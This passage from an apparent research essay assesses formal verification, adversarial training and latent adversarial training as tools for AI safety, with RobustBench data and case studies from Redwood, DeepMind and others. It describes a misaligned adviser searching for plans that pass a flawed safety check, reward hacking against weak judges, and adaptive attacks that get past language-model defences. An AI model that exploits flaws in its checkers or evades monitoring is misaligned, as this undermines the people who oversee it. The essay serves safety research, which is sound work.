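With δ at one in a million, η at one in 100,000 and n at 10,000 steps, the bound is just over 10%, and almost all of it comes from the world model's errors. Lowering the bound to one in a million over that many steps would require a world model accurate to about one part in ten billion at each step. That accuracy is conceivable when modeling a well-understood machine, but not when predicting what a stranger will say in a conversation.

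Andrew Dickson made a broader objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, he argued, so they apply to the physical world only as far as the model connecting the two is accurate. The threats that most worry people, such as engineered diseases, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail. The proofs would also need measurements of the world's present state that nobody has.

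A capable, misaligned adviser creates a further difficulty. It searches many plans for one that passes the check, and a plan can pass because it is safe or because the world model is wrong about it. The more thoroughly the adviser searches, the more likely it is to find plans that pass because of the model's errors, much as the Lego robot found the gap in its reward. The model's average error understates this danger, because the adviser has a reason to look for the places where the error is largest.

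Supporters can answer that a world model may be cautious instead of exact. It can include every outcome that experts consider possible, so that a plan passes only if it is safe in all of them. This is a good answer when useful plans can still pass. An electricity grid operator, for example, knows the physics of the network and can list most of what might fail. In an open-ended setting, where the model must include every possible reaction from other people, probably almost no plan would pass, as Seshia and colleagues warned about city traffic.

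Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check other AI systems' proposals, and to demonstrate it in bounded fields such as energy networks and supply chains. That choice of fields fits the evidence, because people can write down both the dynamics and the harm in them, as they could for aircraft collisions. A system that gave better advice in these fields would also be useful even if it could do nothing else.

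### Proofs from understanding a network

Another line of work proves properties of the network itself and tries to shorten the proof by first finding out how the network operates. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on each transformer's accuracy over all possible inputs rather than only those within a norm ball.

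The input has four places, each holding one of 64 numbers, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them, but this becomes impractical for longer inputs because each extra place multiplies the work by 64. Gross and colleagues instead studied how the network solves the task. It attends most to the largest number and copies that number to the output, so a proof can bound how strongly the attention favours larger numbers and how reliably the copying works, without checking every combination.

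Across 102 proof strategies tested on 151 trained networks, shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of how the network works, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This suggests an objective test for interpretability, which often relies on explanations that merely look plausible. A correct and complete explanation should let someone prove more with less computation.

The main obstacle was noise in the trained network, which behaves roughly as the explanation describes but with many small deviations that have no apparent pattern. A proof has to allow for the possibility that these deviations all add up in the worst direction, even if they mostly cancel in practice. This already weakened the bounds for a one-layer network, and the errors have more chances to grow in networks with more layers. Interval bounds were too loose in the two-input network for a related reason.

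The task also has an exact right answer, the largest number. A proof about a language model's honesty would need an equally exact account of honesty, or at least of some mechanism inside the model that produces it. If researchers could identify a part of the network that represents whether an action is authorised, they might prove that forbidden actions never follow when that part is inactive. Such a proof would come closer to a guarantee about the model's aims than any certificate about its outputs, but nobody has one for a large model.

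### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems now produce proofs of hard research theorems that a computer can check line by line. This removes the labor that used to make formal methods impractical for most software. When Klein and colleagues verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, in 2009, the proof took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. If AI systems can do most of that work, engineers could verify far more of the software around a model, including the firewall, the permission system and the program that checks proofs. They would not need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checker would reject a faulty one.

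AI is also improving the verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who had earlier helped to find the unsafe encounters in ACAS Xu, used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in VNN-COMP with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0, and it was not among the eight tools the competition listed for giving wrong answers or failing to supply a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof whenever it declares a property true. A small checker could then catch mistakes in verifiers whose code no person has read closely.

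Even a better prover may have no short proof to find. Finding a counterexample to a network's property is NP-complete, so most computer scientists would expect some true properties to have no short proof in any system of logic. Mathematicians tend to work on statements that are true for a reason someone could grasp, but a trained network may satisfy a property only because billions of small effects happen to balance. An AI prover then faces the same explosion of cases as any other verifier. The results of Gross and colleagues are consistent with this, since their proofs became short only where the network had a mechanism simple enough to describe.

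A prover also does not choose which theorem to prove. In mathematics, the statement usually comes first and everyone agrees on what it means. Mythos 5 had no such statement, so even a system that could prove any true theorem about the model would have had nothing to prove. AI might help draft specifications by proposing candidates and searching for behaviour that satisfies them but that people would reject. People would still have to decide whether each example was acceptable, which is validation rather than verification, and a misaligned assistant would be a poor choice to help them.

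### DeepMind's approach in 2025

Google DeepMind's plans for advanced AI give proof a small role. Rohin Shah, who in 2019 had doubted that anyone could formally specify what people want from such systems, later joined the company and was the lead author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and systems, and it concentrates on the first two. A classifier that labels an altered sloth a race car would count as a mistake, so the failures that most certificates address fall largely outside the paper's main concern, unless someone exploits them on purpose.

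Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to build a model with the right aims, using AI assistance to judge its behaviour and training it on cases where it is likely to go wrong. They then assume this may have failed, and use monitoring and access controls to limit what a misaligned model could do. Interpretability supports both lines of defence, and neither depends on a formal proof about the network.

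Kohli and colleagues set out three tasks in 2019: searching for violations, training against them, and proving that none remain. This plan has clear counterparts to the first two but not the third. The access controls are the most natural place to reintroduce proof, because they are ordinary software with rules that engineers can write down. A proof there would establish that a model cannot reach a system it has no permission to use. It would not cover what the model does with the permissions it has, and developers are granting agents more permissions as they delegate more work to them.

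## Did the small problem prepare the field for larger ones?

Christiano supported adversarial training and verification as practice for harder problems, so his view can be right even if norm balls don't resemble real threats. But it requires that later researchers used something from the work, such as a training method, a tool, a way of testing defences or the skills of the people involved. Most of what safety researchers took up came from adversarial training and attacks, which search for failures. Proof methods also found new uses, mainly in control engineering. Safety researchers could have borrowed the attacks even if nobody had ever certified a network, although people often credit attacks and proof methods together.

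### Nine thousand papers

Nicholas Carlini, lead author of the 2019 guide to testing defences, presented his field to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale in a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress on this one small problem". The problem was making image classifiers withstand small perturbations, and most of the papers did not involve proofs. He said that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had risen steadily until 2020 and then plateaued. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have been around 90% by the time he spoke.

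This can be checked against the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe in *RobustBench*. The table shows the best result up to the end of each year for l∞ perturbations of 8/255. The 2018 figure comes from a copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website.

| Year | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
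| 2022 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

The record rose by 22 points in the first two years and by 8 in the next four, so progress slowed sharply but did not stop. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 98 networks on this leaderboard. It reports a higher top score, 75.28%, for a network that RobustBench lists at 73.10%, presumably because RobustBench's figure includes a further attack that fooled the network more often. None of the 98 networks was published after 2024, and the leaderboard cannot show whether the problem became too hard or researchers turned to other things.

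Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tried to explain the slowdown in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They set the 2024 record by training on 300 million artificial images, beating the previous best by about three points. From the trend across many networks, they predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power researchers used. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

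They also found, in a small study, that people labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the rest no longer looked like their original class. Carlini's remark that any five-year-old could solve this problem is true of his example, a cat that a classifier labels guacamole, but not of the whole test. The best network was about 26 points below a perfect score but only about 16 points below people. The result also weakens the assumption that changes within a radius of 8/255 are too small to alter an image's correct label.

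Verified accuracy for ReLU networks at the same radius rose even more slowly, by less than four points between 2018 and 2026. One certified network in the leaderboard copy has 32.24% verified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack. A perfect verifier could therefore raise that network's verified accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so its low score comes from what it learned and not from the proof method.

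Research on a problem can produce useful methods even if the problem stays unsolved. The plateau therefore counts less against the field's value as practice for larger problems than against its results.

### No formula for harm

Carlini expected alignment researchers to have a harder time because his own field at least had the precise goal of giving the altered image its original label. He did not know how to write a function that equals 1 when a language model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Researchers can substitute something measurable, such as the probability that a reply begins by agreeing to help. But a low probability of one opening does not show that the model would refuse every version of the request.

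Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026, first posted in 2025) that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones. Limiting the attacker to a norm ball made sense for images because the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the right answer, so it is not an attack. A language model should refuse to give certain instructions whatever the prompt, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to.

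Certified defences for images relied on that limit, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of equally principled defences without one. Their view is too pessimistic about narrow systems, since erase-and-check and the filter for a tax chatbot both come with proofs, but it is much more accurate for general assistants.

Rando and colleagues still defend small problems. They recommend precise sub-problems for research aimed at scientific understanding, and argue that a field that can't make progress on these has little hope of making progress on vaguer ones. Critics of the earlier work might reply that researchers are now studying real threats, which were always going to be harder. Rando and colleagues discuss this reply, and it is somewhat persuasive, because measurable progress could decline simply because researchers have stopped choosing problems for being easy to measure.

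Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems that they can solve without also solving adversarial examples. That may be difficult, because many alignment proposals use one AI system to judge or train another. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* explains that if the main system is rewarded whenever the judge approves, training pushes it towards behaviour that the judge wrongly approves. Even superhuman systems can have such weaknesses. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train that program.

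This connects robustness to misalignment more directly than the stop-sign example did. But the judge would have to withstand any behaviour the main system could produce, and a certificate for small changes would cover very few of those behaviours. FAR.AI therefore favoured alignment methods that still work when the judge has weaknesses.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers studying image classifiers also learned how easily a weak test can make a defence look strong. Carlini demonstrated this with a defence published at a leading security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images, and the designers' attack raised its accuracy to 100% on the sample he used. An attack that raises accuracy is probably searching in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

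Researchers responded by standardising strong tests. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures in the original publications. But AutoAttack can miss weaknesses too. One network on the leaderboard was 71.28% accurate against AutoAttack, but only 64.20% accurate when testers also used images designed to fool a related network. The leaderboard therefore also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

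Most people who built defences for language models did not learn this lesson. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers judge that language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier.

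The study is still good evidence that the earlier work trained people. Carlini and Tramèr had spent years testing image defences, and the other authors included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience has so influenced red-teaming, the practice of trying to make a system misbehave, at companies that build the most capable models. But the underlying principle, that an attacker should be assumed to know how a defence works, is much older than adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues trace it to an 1883 cryptography paper.

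The attack methods transferred less well to language models. On images, automatic search finds errors far more effectively than people do, because a computer can calculate which small change to each pixel will most increase the model's error. That calculation is harder to apply to words, and skilled people still find weaknesses in language models that automatic searches miss. Nasr and colleagues therefore added a competition with more than 500 participants to their automated tests. Carlini said he could tell in two days whether an image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

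### Adversarial training on stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) applied adversarial training to text without a norm ball in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They worked mainly at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that presented the task as similar to work future safety engineers would need to do. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier blocked continuations that introduced a physical injury. Injury has no formal definition, so people labelled the examples.

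Contractors wrote passages that described injuries but got past the classifier. A language model then paraphrased some of these passages, and later a tool showed the contractors which words mattered most and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier on almost 19,000 passages from these attacks.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fool the classifier, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
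| Time to fool the classifier, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The training slowed deliberate attacks but did not reduce the failure rate on ordinary passages. More encouragingly for Christiano's argument, readers liked the stories just as much even though the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, because the first model could write another continuation. A system can use a large margin of safety when its rejected outputs are this easy to replace.

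Four months later, Redwood Research said that its first report had been too positive. It had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed, and had fallen well short. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher found a passage that the classifier let through, in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. Redwood suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style. That would make it better at resisting their attacks without making it better at recognising injuries, a weakness similar to that of the norm-ball defences.

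Redwood also concluded that it had chosen the wrong kind of failure to study. Its classifier could fail simply by misunderstanding a sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. Redwood was most worried about failures that require skill, such as breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information. The researchers learned a good deal about how to run such experiments, but they said they made much less progress on alignment than they had hoped.

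### A norm ball inside the network

Later researchers brought the norm ball back in a different place. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturbed the values inside a network instead of its input. Let f be the layers up to a chosen point and g the layers after it. For each training input x with correct output y, the network learns to reduce

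the largest error of g(f(x) + δ), compared with y, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Ordinary adversarial training adds the perturbation δ to the input x, but here the attacker adds it to the hidden values f(x) and so can create a faulty internal state without finding an input that produces it. This is close to Christiano and Hubinger's proposal to train on descriptions of situations that nobody can write out in full.

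The small two-input network from the first section shows why training against hidden changes might help. At the input (0.6, 0.2), its hidden values are 0.4 and 0.3, and the margin is 0.3. An attacker who can change each hidden value by 0.2 can reach 0.2 and 0.5, where the margin is −0.1. No input within 0.1 of the original produces those hidden values, but (0.6, 0.4), which is 0.2 away, does. Training against the hidden change therefore prepares the network for an input that a search within 0.1 would never reach. Other hidden changes may not match any input, and training against those could be wasted effort.

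Casper and colleagues use hidden perturbations to stand in for failures that developers have not foreseen, and state that they do not care about the perturbations for their own sake. On ImageNet photographs, they tested 18 kinds of attack absent from training. Their method improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On Redwood's injury data, the advantage was only 1.1%.

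They also report that robustness training sometimes backfired. Training against small pixel changes made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks. In some experiments, both kinds of training made a language model more likely to show bad behaviour the researchers had planted in it.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed a language model's hidden activations to push it towards specific harmful replies, and trained it to refuse anyway. They limited the l2 norm of the perturbations at four layers. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of the most effective of six kinds of attack fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, while the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method needed about one thirty-sixth of the computing time of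 an earlier method that searched for harmful prompts token by token.

This is the best evidence that norm-ball research helped language-model safety. Hidden values are ordinary numbers, so the efficient searches developed for pixels work on them, and the norm limits the search. But the researchers could still get round the training by hand, and Nasr and colleagues found failures in other defences, which is a reason not to rely on six attacks. The method's results also come from adversarial training, not verification.

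### Verifiers in control engineering

Proof methods have been most useful outside image research where a network controls a machine whose equations of motion are known. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, trained controllers that provably bring a system to a target state and keep it there. Along with each controller, they trained a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. They then had to prove, for every state in a region that the system cannot leave, that

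V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(current state),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.01, V falls to less than one ten-thousandth of its starting value within 1,000 steps, so the system must approach the target.

The researchers used attacks to find states that broke this rule and trained the networks on them. They then proved that the rule held throughout the region, using linear bounds and branch and bound, the same combination that the leading verifiers use for image certificates. The attacks made training fast, and the proof ruled out any violations the attacks had missed.

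Norm-ball research deserves only part of the credit for preparing the field for larger problems. In 2017, Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to check advice given to aircraft, so engineering problems motivated verification from early on. Work on image classifiers contributed faster bounds, software that runs on graphics processors and a large supply of test problems. These help engineers but do little for people trying to make general-purpose agents safe.

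### What DeepMind's researchers worked on after 2021

Some of DeepMind's researchers had moved from proof towards adversarial training before 2021. Sven Gowal led both the 2018 work on interval bounds and the October 2020 paper that reached 65.87% on the RobustBench leaderboard. The 2020 work used the same images and norm ball, but tested networks with strong attacks instead of certificates.

Several members of the team later worked on language models. Jonathan Uesato, Po-Sen Huang and Sumanth Dathathri co-wrote *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a chatbot called Sparrow. The researchers wrote rules for Sparrow in ordinary language, and people then tried to make it break them and succeeded 8% of the time. As in DeepMind's earlier programme, the researchers stated what the system should do and searched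 for violations, but they used human judgement instead of formal specifications and did not attempt a proof.

Uesato also led a 2022 study that trained language models on mathematics problems and compared feedback on each step of the reasoning with feedback on the final answer alone. In 2024 Dathathri, Huang, Gowal, Kohli and others published a method for watermarking a language model's text so that software can recognise it later. Their co-authors included Johannes Welbl and Robert Stanforth, who had also worked on the earlier verification papers. Kohli also co-authored DeepMind's 2022 paper on AlphaTensor, a system that discovers faster ways to multiply matrices.

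Krishnamurthy Dvijotham continued to work on certificates. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Dvijotham, Carlini, Tramèr and others placed an existing image-cleaning model in front of an existing classifier and applied randomised smoothing to the pair. They certified 71% of ImageNet test images at an l2 radius of 0.5 without training either model for robustness. This is the only later paper described here that certifies a network's answers, and it does so within a norm ball.
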